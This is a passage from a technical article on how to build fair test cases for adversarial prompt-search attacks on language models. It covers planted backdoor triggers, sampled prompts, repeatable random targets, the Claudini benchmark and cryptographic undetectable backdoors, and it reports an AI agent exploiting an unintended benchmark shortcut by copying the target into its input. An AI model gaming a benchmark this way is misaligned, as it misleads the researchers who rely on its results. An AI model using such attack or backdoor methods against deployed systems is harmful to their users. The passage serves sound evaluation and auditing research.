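### How fine-tuning changes the loss around the trigger

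Fine-tuning might give the trigger a lower loss on its target output than any similar string. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at the planted triggers. If GCG found no string with a lower loss, they counted the trigger as a local optimum.

| Smaller model (1.4 billion parameters) | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers that GCG could not improve | 5.5% | about 33% |
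| Reduction in the loss after 50 GCG steps | 70% | 30% |

Even in the second round, GCG found a string with lower loss near about two-thirds of the triggers. It checks only a sample of the possible swaps, so the true share of triggers that are local optima may be less than the remaining third. A search that minimises the token-forcing loss would therefore usually move on from a planted trigger if it came across one. This explains much of the low recall, because the contestants' searches minimised that loss.

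The extra training before the second round seems to have worked at least partly as intended. The triggers became local optima more often, and Straznickas and colleagues found it harder to force the targets from random starting points. Maloyan and colleagues also needed more steps to find better strings near the triggers. A builder can make planted cases harder by training the model against the attacks that will be tested on them. But this may make the test unfair, because the model will resist those attacks in particular, and a new kind of attack might do well only because the builder hadn't trained the model against it.

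Fine-tuning can also make targets easier to reach. In the second-round models, Straznickas and colleagues started the search for one target's trigger from the known trigger for another. This was often much faster than starting from random tokens or ordinary text, even when the triggers and targets were unrelated, and sometimes GCG needed only one to three steps. The result surprised Straznickas and colleagues, who guessed that training had created some structure in the model that connects the triggers.

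Maloyan and colleagues describe one team that kept pools of starting strings, filled them with the released triggers, and added each new string that made the model produce a target output. The team's results therefore depended partly on information that an attacker wouldn't have about an ordinary model. The simplest ways to avoid this are to keep all the triggers secret or to plant only one per model. Planting only one requires a separate fine-tuning run for every test case, while the organisers got 1,000 trigger-target pairs from one run.

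It is therefore an open question whether planted triggers are easier or harder to find than natural solutions, and the answer probably depends on the training. The contest measurements only compare two sets of fine-tuned models. To compare planted triggers with natural solutions, someone could sample prompts from the original model, as in the previous section, and plant triggers and targets of the same lengths in a copy of it. They would then run the same attack with the same budget on both, and start GCG at the known solutions in each.

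A natural solution, where the target is the model's greedy continuation of a random prompt, may well not be a local optimum. The continuation can have a low probability, which leaves a lot of room for a neighbouring prompt to do better. A planted trigger usually has a much lower loss, because training minimised that loss directly. But a very low loss at one string does little to help a search if the loss is high at all the neighbouring strings, and near-misses in the training data tend to push up the loss at those strings.

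### Six planted triggers recovered with SODA

In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars and colleagues also ran SODA on the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the first round. They report that it exactly recovered six planted triggers, each in under 1,000 iterations. The contestants had not managed exact recovery.

The model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of its 100 targets. SODA recovered six of them, but Skapars and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, don't say how many they tried to recover. The success rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if they tried all 1,000, to 100%, if they tried only six.

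The six triggers are also among the shorter kinds, with no full sentences like the one about magic leap. Four are lists of five unrelated words, and two are strings of 13 or 14 random characters. On GPT-2 XL, which is about the same size, SODA recovered 92.2% of random five-token prompts, though it was allowed up to 100,000 iterations. It should also be able to recover short triggers made of common words.

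SODA also had more information than the contestants, who had only the text of the target. It received the logits that the model computes when it answers the trigger, so the planted trigger matches perfectly and has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Measurements by Straznickas and colleagues suggest that the contestants' loss function instead led away from most of the triggers.

An auditor would have these logits only if someone had recorded them when the trigger was used, which could happen if a company logs its model's outputs in detail and later finds a suspicious one. An auditor who only suspects that a model might produce a certain command would not have them, because nobody can compute the logits that follow an unknown trigger. For that auditor, SODA's much lower recovery rate from text alone is the better guide.

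## Random targets that the model could be told to repeat

Planting a trigger lets the builder choose the target, but it changes the model under test. The fourth construction also allows any target and leaves the model as it is. The builder draws a random string of tokens as the target and gives the attacker more tokens than the target contains. An instruction to repeat, followed by the target itself, should then be a solution. To build a case:

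1. Draw T tokens at random from the vocabulary, and draw again if the string contains control tokens or changes when decoded and re-encoded.
2. Allow the attacker L tokens, with L greater than T.
3. Write an instruction of L − T tokens, such as "Repeat this text exactly:", and put the target after it.
4. Run the model on this prompt, together with any fixed text around it, and check that the greedy continuation begins with the target.
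5. If it doesn't, try other wordings, and drop the target if none of them works.

A prompt that passes step 4 is the known solution. A builder who skips that step has only a good reason to expect one.

### Why the input has to be longer than the target

A model would almost never write a random string of tokens unprompted. Each input has only one greedy continuation, so inputs shorter than the target can't produce most such strings. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open chat model, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so at most one in 152,064 ten-token targets has a nine-token input that produces it.

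With 15 input tokens, there are about 8 × 10^25 times as many possible inputs as ten-token targets. That is enough inputs to cover every target, but it doesn't prove that any particular target is reachable, because the model may answer nearly all of those inputs with ordinary text. The repeat instruction gives a reason to think that some input will produce the chosen target.

Brute force can't prove that a solution exists either, because the chance that any of a million inputs produces a given random ten-token target is below 10^-45. For the same reason, blind guessing won't work here, though it could solve most of the 2023 brute-force tests.

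### Whether the model will repeat the target

Models often copy by matching context. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model finding where the tokens it has just written appeared earlier in the prompt and outputting the token that came next there. This works well for random strings because each token almost always has a single successor. A string of ten random Qwen tokens has only about a 0.03% chance of containing a repeated token. The first token is harder to copy because the model has not yet written anything to match, so the instruction has to start the copying.

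Copying becomes unreliable when the text repeats itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues found that leading models copied random strings of letters almost perfectly but often stopped too early or too late on long runs of the same letter. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings built from two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 tokens long and chosen to contain repeated passages. All three models failed on a substantial share of them. Ten-token targets drawn from a large vocabulary are far from these conditions, but longer targets or a smaller set of symbols would come closer.

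For short random targets, the greater danger is a token that the model can't reproduce at all. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, sometimes from different text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens in a wide range of open models. They used each model's weights to pick the 2% of tokens that seemed most likely to be under-trained, then tested these with prompts that make a model very likely to repeat a normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all of these prompts.

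One such token is enough to spoil a target. If a share q of the vocabulary is under-trained, a ten-token target contains at least one under-trained token with probability 1 − (1 − q)^10. Their counts give the following:

| Model | Under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary | Ten-token targets affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20 of 32,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 800 of 256,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
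| Llama-3 8B | 556 of 128,256 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 of 151,646 | 1.6% | 15% |

These are minimum estimates, because Land and Bartolo ran the prompts only on the suspicious 2% of tokens. For Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens they tested were under-trained, so there are probably many more among the tokens they didn't test.

Stricter tests give much higher failure rates. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that Llama 2 failed to repeat 6,425 of its 32,000 tokens, or 20%, when tested on each one with a single prompt wording and no randomness in the output. At that rate, 89% of ten-token targets would contain at least one token that the model fails to repeat. The gap is partly because Land and Bartolo left out tokens that don't correspond to readable text and counted only tokens to which the model gave almost no probability.

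Newer models still have this problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's failed at least one of three tests: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. Only the repetition test matters here, so these figures are upper limits on the share of tokens that would fail for a builder who uses the same wording.

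Estimates of how often a repeat prompt works range from under 1% to 89% of targets for the same family of models, so a builder can't assume that it will work. Testing the prompt takes one ten-token generation per target.

### The *Claudini* benchmark

The best-known use of this construction is in *Claudini*, whose AI agents try to improve on 33 published attacks. Each target is ten random tokens, each input is 15 tokens long, and only the model's standard chat markers surround the input. By the paper's formula, one run of a model with N parameters on n tokens takes 2Nn operations. The budget of 10^17 operations allows at most about 290,000 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on the 25 input and target tokens, and fewer once the chat markers are included.

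The paper uses random targets because they have no meaning for an attack to exploit. If the target were "Sure, here is a poem", an attack could do well by trying words related to poems and requests, and its score would partly reflect how well it suits that kind of target. The paper calls random strings "incompressible", so a method would have to succeed by lowering the loss. It adds that the task is known to be achievable when the input is longer than the target, for instance by telling the model to repeat the target. This argument applies to such targets in general and doesn't replace checking each one.

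The agents developed their methods on five training targets, and the paper then measured the loss on targets that the agents had not seen. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Average loss | Implied probability per target token | Implied probability of the whole target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest published attack, as published | 4.02 | 1.8% | 4 × 10^-18 |
| The same attack after automated tuning | 2.45 | 8.6% | 2 × 10^-11 |
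| Best method by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% | 7% |

An agent running another model, Kimi K2.6, did equally well, with a loss of 0.24. Each method was selected by its loss on the training targets, so the selection doesn't make these figures look better than they are. The published attack was tuned partly on the training targets, where its loss was 1.70.

The probabilities in the table assume that each loss is an average over the ten target tokens. The paper's formula adds up the token losses, but its pseudocode for these attacks averages them, and only an average fits the size of the reported losses. A model that gave every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 152,064, or 11.9, per token and 119 for the whole target. The weakest attacks in the comparison have losses between 12 and 18, so they leave the target tokens about as likely as they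 would be under that model, or less likely.

### Why a low loss is not a solved case

The benchmark ranks attacks by loss, whereas a test case is judged by whether the model produces the target. Greedy decoding is certain to produce the target if the total loss is below 0.69, or 0.069 per token for a ten-token target. Even the agent's loss of 0.26 per token is well above that.

At an average loss of 0.26, the model may or may not output a ten-token target. If every token has a probability of 77%, each is the most likely at its position and the attack has succeeded. If nine are nearly certain and the tenth has a probability of 7%, the average loss is about the same, but the model will probably output a different tenth token.

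Averaging over targets also hides how many the attack solved. The standard deviation of the agent's score is 0.4, which is larger than the average. Since the score is a loss and can't be negative, a few targets must have much higher losses than the rest. Suppose there were ten targets, eight with a loss of 0.05 and two with a loss of 1.1. The average would be 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.42, close to the published figures. The attack would certainly have solved eight targets and quite possibly failed on the other two. Other sets of losses fit the same average and standard deviation but give different pass rates.

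The published attack's score of 4.02 is less ambiguous. A token with a probability of 1.8% can be the model's top choice only if every other token in the vocabulary is even less likely, and this would have to happen at position after position. The attack therefore probably produced almost none of its targets. For scores nearer zero, we would have to count the targets the model wrote out to know how many cases an attack solved.

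### The agent that started from the answer

Within eight attempts, a third agent, running GPT-5.5, found that an attack can put the target into its own starting input, because the input is longer than the target. The other attacks begin with random tokens and have to find all 15. This one has little left to find beyond a few tokens that get the model to start repeating. Its loss on the unseen targets was 0.04, the lowest in the comparison, which corresponds to a 67% probability of producing a whole target.

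The researchers called the shortcut valid but unintended. They told the agent not to pursue it and left the method out of the main comparison. The agent's best method without the shortcut scored 2.10, not much better than the tuned published attack.

Telling the model to repeat the target is a valid solution under the definition of a test case. The inputs are within the allowed length and contain no forbidden tokens, and anyone can run them to check whether the target appears. For someone who only wants the model to output a given string, this shortcut works better than any of the searches.

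But we learn very little about search from this result, because the method was given most of the solution. It works only if the attacker may copy the target into the input and the model is willing to repeat it. An attacker with fewer tokens than the target can't copy it in full, and a model instructed to write something else may not repeat it. On a prompt-injection benchmark, in which the attacker hides text in material that a model has been asked to work on, the agents' methods generally kept their lead over the tuned published attacks, while the shortcut method fell behind those attacks.

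The builder makes every known solution with the same recipe, an instruction to repeat the target, so anyone who thinks of the recipe can solve every case in the benchmark. When the builder instead samples a prompt as the known solution, an attack can't work it out from the target without searching.

The repeat shortcut is hard to block without losing the guarantee that a solution exists. Forbidding the target's tokens in the input blocks it, but also rules out the repeat prompt, which was the only solution the builder knew of. Cutting the input to ten tokens leaves no room for an instruction. The researchers kept the allowed inputs unchanged and restricted how an attack may choose its starting point. That preserves the guarantee, but somebody has to read each attack's code to enforce the restriction. Counting how many tokens the final input shares with the target, as Denamganaï and Subr did,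 would also help, since an ordinary search could drift towards copying too.

The excluded method's loss of 0.04 makes it very likely that most of the unseen targets have a solution on Qwen-2.5-7B, so the other attacks' high losses there reflect weak searches. That evidence doesn't extend to Llama-2-7B, where the method that had a loss of 0.26 on Qwen had a loss of 4.49. This was worse than the 3.41 of the published attack without tuning, although the method's agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on Llama-2-7B. The method may suit that model badly. Some targets may also have no solution, since Llama 2 failed to repeat a fifth of its own tokens in *GlitchProber*'s test. Without a checked repeat prompt for each target, nobody can say how many of those cases had a solution.

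## What makes a test case fair

Each of the four constructions can supply an input that works, but that alone doesn't make a score on the test meaningful. The test must also be fair, meaning that attacks that would find existing solutions in the real evaluation pass it, and attacks that would miss them fail.

### The same problem as the real evaluation

The test case should match the evaluation in the number and position of the tokens the attack controls, the fixed text around them, and the forbidden tokens. ARCA, for example, did far better on LLaMA when its tokens came after the user's question than when they came before it. An auditor who had tested ARCA only in the easier position would have been far too confident that its failures in the harder one meant no working prompt existed.

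In their 2019 advice on image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues say that anyone trying to break a defence should stay within the limits it is said to withstand. Test cases should follow the same rule. If a developer claims that no 20-token suffix can make a chatbot write a certain text, the test cases should allow 20-token suffixes. Allowing 40 tokens would make the attack look better than it is at 20, and allowing 10 would probably make it look worse. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* treats overrating an attack as the more dangerous error, because it can make a vulnerable system look safe.

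### Scoring the known solution and the alternatives

The builder should check the known solution with the same code that will score the attacks. Otherwise some known solutions may fail in the real scoring, for instance because the batch size differs. If a tenth of them do, an attack that returned every known solution would score 90%, and a reader who saw a score of 85% could not tell how much of the shortfall was due to the attack.

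Two dummy attacks can catch errors in a test case or its scoring. One returns the known solution and should score 100%. The other returns random tokens and should score close to zero. A higher score means the targets are too common or the scoring accepts too much.

The scoring code also has to accept alternative solutions. A two-token case with a prevalence of one in a million has about 2,500 solutions. An attack that always found one of them, uniformly at random, would score 100% if every working input counted and 0.04% if only exact recovery did.

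### Baselines that mostly fail

If blind guessing solves most of the cases, a high score is weak evidence of an attack's strength. Guessing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − π)^n, so the builder has to weigh the prevalence π against the budget of n model runs. Budgets have grown since 2023. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), an open-source toolbox for prompt searches, allows each search 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. By the formula in *Claudini*, that is enough for about 300,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 tokens. Guessing with that many runs would solve about 26% of cases with a prevalence of one in a million. Keeping that share below 5% would require a prevalence of less than about one in six million.

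Blind guessing is easy to beat, so it is useful to add a second baseline that searches step by step, as the attack does, but without the attack's main source of information. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 attacks on four open models and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5. The difference was not statistically significant. In that experiment, trying token swaps and keeping the good ones worked about as well without a gradient. If an attack beats guessing but not a search like RAL, its gradients may not be helping.

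Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks case by case. If a gradient-free search solves cases that a gradient-based attack misses, the gradient-based attack can be improved, even if its overall score is higher.

### How planting can give the answer away

Planting a solution can make a problem easier than a natural one. Researchers who write programs for the satisfiability problem have studied this closely. In that problem, the program has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", is true. In the version called 3-SAT, each clause has three entries. Some of the fastest programs can find solutions but can't prove that none exists, so when they fail, as when a prompt search fails, a solution may still exist.

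*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore) explains that researchers usually removed unsolvable test problems by running a slower program that can prove a problem has no solution. This limits the tests to problems small enough for the slower program. The natural alternative is to choose a hidden assignment A (a true or false value for every variable), draw random clauses, and keep only those that A satisfies, so that A is a known solution.

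There are eight ways to place the "nots" in a clause of three variables, and the hidden assignment A violates exactly one of them. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 entries agree with A. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) points out that an entry therefore agrees with A 4/7 of the time. A solver can exploit this by setting each variable to the value that agrees with most of its entries. With 4.25 clauses per variable, near the density where random problems are hardest, a variable appears about 13 times and the majority is right for roughly 70% of variables. With 20 clauses per variable, it appears about 60 times and the majority is right for roughly 87%.

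Achlioptas and colleagues compared these problems with random ones that had no planted solution. One solver, zChaff, made 100 to 100,000 times fewer decisions on the planted problems. The two kinds were about equally hard for another solver, Satz, because it always tries "false" before "true" and so ignores the majority. Planting can therefore change the ranking of two attacks as well as their overall scores.

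Their remedy was to hide two opposite assignments, A and its complement, by discarding every clause that either one violates. The two biases cancel out, and zChaff found these problems about as hard as problems generated without a hidden assignment. But according to Jia and colleagues, WalkSAT, which changes one variable at a time, can still solve them in polynomial time. Once a few variables agree with one of the hidden assignments, the neighbouring variables tend to follow.

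Jia and colleagues hid a single assignment and changed the mix of clauses instead. They drew a clause in which t entries agree with A with probability proportional to q^t, where q is below 1, so that clauses agreeing strongly with A became rarer. The three kinds of clause have total weights of 3q, 3q² and q³, so the share of entries that agree with A is

(3q + 6q² + 3q³) / (3 × (3q + 3q² + q³))

which equals one half when q² + q = 1, or q ≈ 0.618. At this value, counting entries reveals nothing about A. zChaff found these balanced problems about as hard as unplanted ones, and at 5.5 clauses per variable WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with their size.

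In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) studied when planting a solution leaves no trace, which they called quiet planting. They demonstrated it on graph colouring, in which a program colours points so that no two linked points match. They coloured the points at random, then drew random links between points of different colours. They argue that large planted graphs have the same properties as random ones as long as the average number of links per point stays below a threshold. In tests with five colours and 100,000 points, a standard solver did equally well on both kinds of graph.

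Their method did not cover satisfiability problems. In *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) extended it to these problems by reweighting the clauses. Their simplest weighting gives the same value of 0.618 for 3-SAT. They describe their results as "presumably-exact conjectures" because some steps of the underlying method lack a proof.

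The theory also applies to test cases made by sampling a prompt. Planting produces each problem with a probability proportional to its number of solutions. According to *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), planting is quiet if, in very large problems, the logarithm of the average number of solutions matches the average of the logarithm of that number, per variable. Roughly, this means that a few problems with enormous numbers of solutions don't dominate the average.

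Sampling a prompt to generate the target also favours targets that many prompts produce. This bias can be large, because language models produce some outputs millions of times more often than others. An attack's score on sampled targets will probably overstate its chances on a target an auditor chose for other reasons.

There is no such simple theory of fine-tuning a trigger into a model, and nobody appears to have found a way to do it without changing how hard the search is. The training can make a search either easier or harder, as it did in the 2023 contest models.

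### No hint in the starting point

Even a well-hidden solution is easy to find when the search starts near it. Achlioptas and colleagues ran WalkSAT on their problems with two hidden assignments, starting with 75% of the variables matching one of them. From that start, the problems were nearly as easy as those with a single naively planted solution. A random start matches about half the variables, and with 10,000 variables it would practically never match 75%.

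In prompt searches, the hint can be the target itself, as when the *Claudini* agent copied the target into its starting input. A hint can also get in by accident. If the builder draws a ten-token prompt using random seed 0, and the attack draws its ten starting tokens from the same vocabulary with the same program and seed, the attack starts at the solution.

A test case can fairly give the search a good starting point if the real evaluation allows one too. When Ben-Tov and Sharif started the search for a jailbreak from a handwritten one, the median success rate of the resulting triggers on new harmful requests more than doubled, although results varied more between runs. Test cases for a method like this should start from the same handwritten text. The starting point may use anything the attacker would have in practice, but nothing derived from the known solution.

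A search can also fail because of an unlucky starting point. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points has worked well for image attacks. Running each test case from several starting points shows whether the search failed by bad luck or fails nearly every time.

### Equal computation and tuning

Ben-Tov and Sharif built their comparison because researchers kept reporting that new attacks improved on one another, but tested them with different models, settings and extra techniques. They gave every attack the same compute limit, roughly what one run of GCG uses with its original settings. PAL, a variant of GCG that chooses its candidate swaps slightly differently, ranked significantly higher than GCG.

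Attacks with the same budget don't always use all of it. Some of the attacks tested, such as those that build the prompt one token at a time, stopped before using a tenth of theirs. An attack that stops early should restart until it has used its full budget. Otherwise, its score reflects a much smaller budget than the other attacks used.

Tuning can matter as much as computation. In *Claudini*, automated tuning cut the loss of the strongest published attack from 4.02 to 2.45. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't tune their attacks for each model, which they list as a limitation. If a researcher tunes a new attack for weeks but runs the older ones with their default settings, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Each attack should get the same number of tuning trials, on cases that don't appear in the final test.

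To support a claim that no solution exists, the budget should also be large enough that more computation wouldn't help. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. If it does, the attack hasn't converged, and some of its failures come from stopping too early. They add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Cases that are too hard

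A test case can have a known solution that no attack could reasonably find. Jia and colleagues created a mild version of this problem by lowering q below 0.618, so that most entries in the clauses disagreed with the hidden assignment. They call these problems deceptive because a solver that follows the majority moves away from the answer. With only 200 variables and q at 0.4, WalkSAT failed on most problems with more than about five clauses per variable, even after 100 million steps. An attack that fails on such cases may still be good at finding solutions in ordinary models.

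Cryptography can make a known solution very hard to find. Suppose part of a language model computes the SHA-256 hash of its input and compares it with a stored hash. If they match, the model writes the target; otherwise it behaves normally. The builder knows the trigger, the input that produces the match, so the case has a known solution. But an input that differs from the trigger by one token has a completely different hash, so the loss doesn't show when the search is close. Reading the weights would reveal the stored hash, but not the text that produced it.

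*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in a classifier. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. For certain training methods, the paper also describes backdoors that remain undetectable to someone who can read the weights. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) builds cryptographic operations into a transformer, with the aim of creating a backdoor that a defender could not trigger even with full access to the weights.

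These guarantees hold only if the cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe, which nobody has proved. The trigger must also come from a set too large to search exhaustively. A trigger of two random GPT-2 tokens offers no protection, because someone could try every pair. Finally, the rest of the model must not provide another way to produce the same output. If the target is a short harmful phrase, an ordinary search might find an unplanned string that produces it without setting off the backdoor.

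When the assumptions hold, every feasible attack fails, so the test can't separate good attacks from bad ones. A search through all possible inputs would still succeed, but calling an attack weak would then mean only that it is weaker than exhaustive search. If no attack has solved a kind of case, the builder can't tell whether the attacks are weak or the case is infeasible. Such cases are worth reporting separately, because dropping them would bias the test towards what today's attacks can do.

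### Several levels of difficulty

If every case has the same difficulty, most attacks will score near 0% or near 100%, and the test can't rank them. For example, SODA's score drops sharply between four-token and ten-token prompts. The builder can vary the number of free tokens, the length of the target, its prevalence, or the amount of fixed text between the attacker's tokens and the output. Changing one at a time shows which ones lower the attack's score.

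Difficulty doesn't always rise steadily with these settings. Krzakala and Zdeborová found that planted colouring problems go from easy to hard and back to easy as the number of links grows. With five colours and more than 16 links per point, the links give so much information about the planted colouring that a standard algorithm finds it quickly. A longer target likewise leaves fewer solutions but gives the search more information. The builder should therefore measure difficulty by running several attacks, not assume it from the settings.

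### What a pass or a failure allows one to infer

If an attack fails on a fair test case, it was too weak to solve that kind of case with that budget. Concluding that it is also too weak for other kinds of cases or other models requires a further argument, such as the one Carlini and colleagues made in 2023, that GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned model.

An attack must pass the test before its failures can be trusted, but passing is not enough, because real solutions may be rarer than those in the test or harder for the search to reach. Suppose an attack solves 95% of the test cases, and an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain output has a solution. If the attack then fails on that output, the auditor would lower this estimate to about 5%. Now suppose the auditor also thinks that, if there is a solution, there is a 30% chance that it is of a kind the attack finds only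 10% of the time. The attack's overall chance of finding a solution if one exists is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10%, or 69.5%, and a failure lowers the estimate only to about 23%.

The doubt is greater if someone may have hidden a trigger on purpose. A competent adversary could use a cryptographic backdoor, and success on ordinary test cases does not show whether a search would find one. The auditor would need other evidence, such as records of how the developers trained the model.

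An auditor who wants to know whether a solution exists should also run several attacks and count a case as solved if any of them solves it. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same for image attacks. Two attacks that each solve 60% of the cases might together solve 60% or nearly all of them, depending on whether they fail on the same cases.

### The four constructions compared

| | Brute force | Sampled prompt | Planted trigger | Repeatable random target |
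|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Up to a million model runs for each candidate text | One model run per case | A fine-tuning run, which can plant many triggers | One short generation for each wording tried |
| Model size | Small: GPT-2 in the 2023 tests | Any model that the attack can handle | Any model that the builder can fine-tune | Any model that reliably repeats text |
| Strength of the guarantee | Strong, on the original model | Strong, if the prompt survives re-encoding and reruns | Strong, but only for the altered model | Strong once the builder has run the repeat prompt, otherwise only likely |
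| Likeness to real targets | Low: unusual tokens that the model happens to produce | Low to moderate: whatever the model writes after the prompt | High: the builder can choose a harmful output | Low in meaning, but the method allows any target |
| Main flaw | Blind guessing can solve the cases | Common targets make many cases easy | Training can make the search easier or harder | An attack can copy the target into its input |

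Each way of building test cases has a main flaw that at least one of the others lacks, so a suite that combines them is harder to pass for the wrong reason.

### An illustrative test suite

As an untested illustration, suppose an auditor wants to know how far to trust a prompt search on an 8-billion-parameter chat model. In the real evaluation, the search controls 20 tokens in the user's message, and the standard chat markers follow them. It has 100,000 model runs per target, split among five random starts. The test cases use the same settings.

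| Cases | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled 20-token prompts, targets of 3 tokens | 40 | Easy level on the original model |
| Sampled 20-token prompts, targets of 8 tokens | 40 | Middle level |
| Sampled 20-token prompts, targets of 20 tokens | 40 | Hard level |
| Planted 20-token triggers, ten in each of three fine-tuned copies | 30 | Targets like those in the audit |
| Repeatable random targets of 8 tokens | 30 | Targets chosen without regard to the model |
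| Random targets of 40 tokens | 30 | Check on the scoring |

The last row has no known solutions. Twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of at least 32,000 can reach at most one 40-token string in 10^90, so a success there would almost certainly mean a scoring error. For the repeatable targets, the auditor forbids starting points that contain the target and reports how many tokens each answer shares with the target.

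The blind-guessing baseline for the sampled cases takes little compute because the cases all share one model and one fixed text. The auditor runs 100,000 random prompts once, compares every output with all 120 targets, and replaces any target that appears among the outputs. The auditor then runs a second batch of 100,000 random prompts to measure how many of the final targets can still be found by guessing.

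The search takes 210 × 100,000 = 21 million model runs. At about 10^12 operations per run, a processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second would need about two and a half days, plus extra time for gradients. The suite leaves out brute force because 30 such cases would take up to a million runs for each candidate text, which could take more compute than all the searches together.

Suppose the attack solves 38 of the 40 easy cases, 22 of the middle ones and 3 of the hard ones. For an auditor who starts from even odds, a failed search lowers the chance that a solution exists as follows, assuming that the real targets resemble the test cases:

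| Target length | Cases solved | Chance of a solution after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 95% | 5% |
| 8 tokens | 55% | 31% |
| 20 tokens | 7.5% | 48% |

Even the 5% is uncertain. With 38 successes out of 40, the true rate could be as low as about 83%, which would leave a 15% chance of a solution. For 20-token targets, a failed search is almost no evidence that a solution doesn't exist.

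The auditor then reruns the attack on the 18 unsolved middle cases, with 200,000 runs each. If the attack solves eight of them, it had not converged, and the 55% solve rate depended as much on the computation budget as on the method. If it solves none, a better algorithm is more likely to help than more computation.
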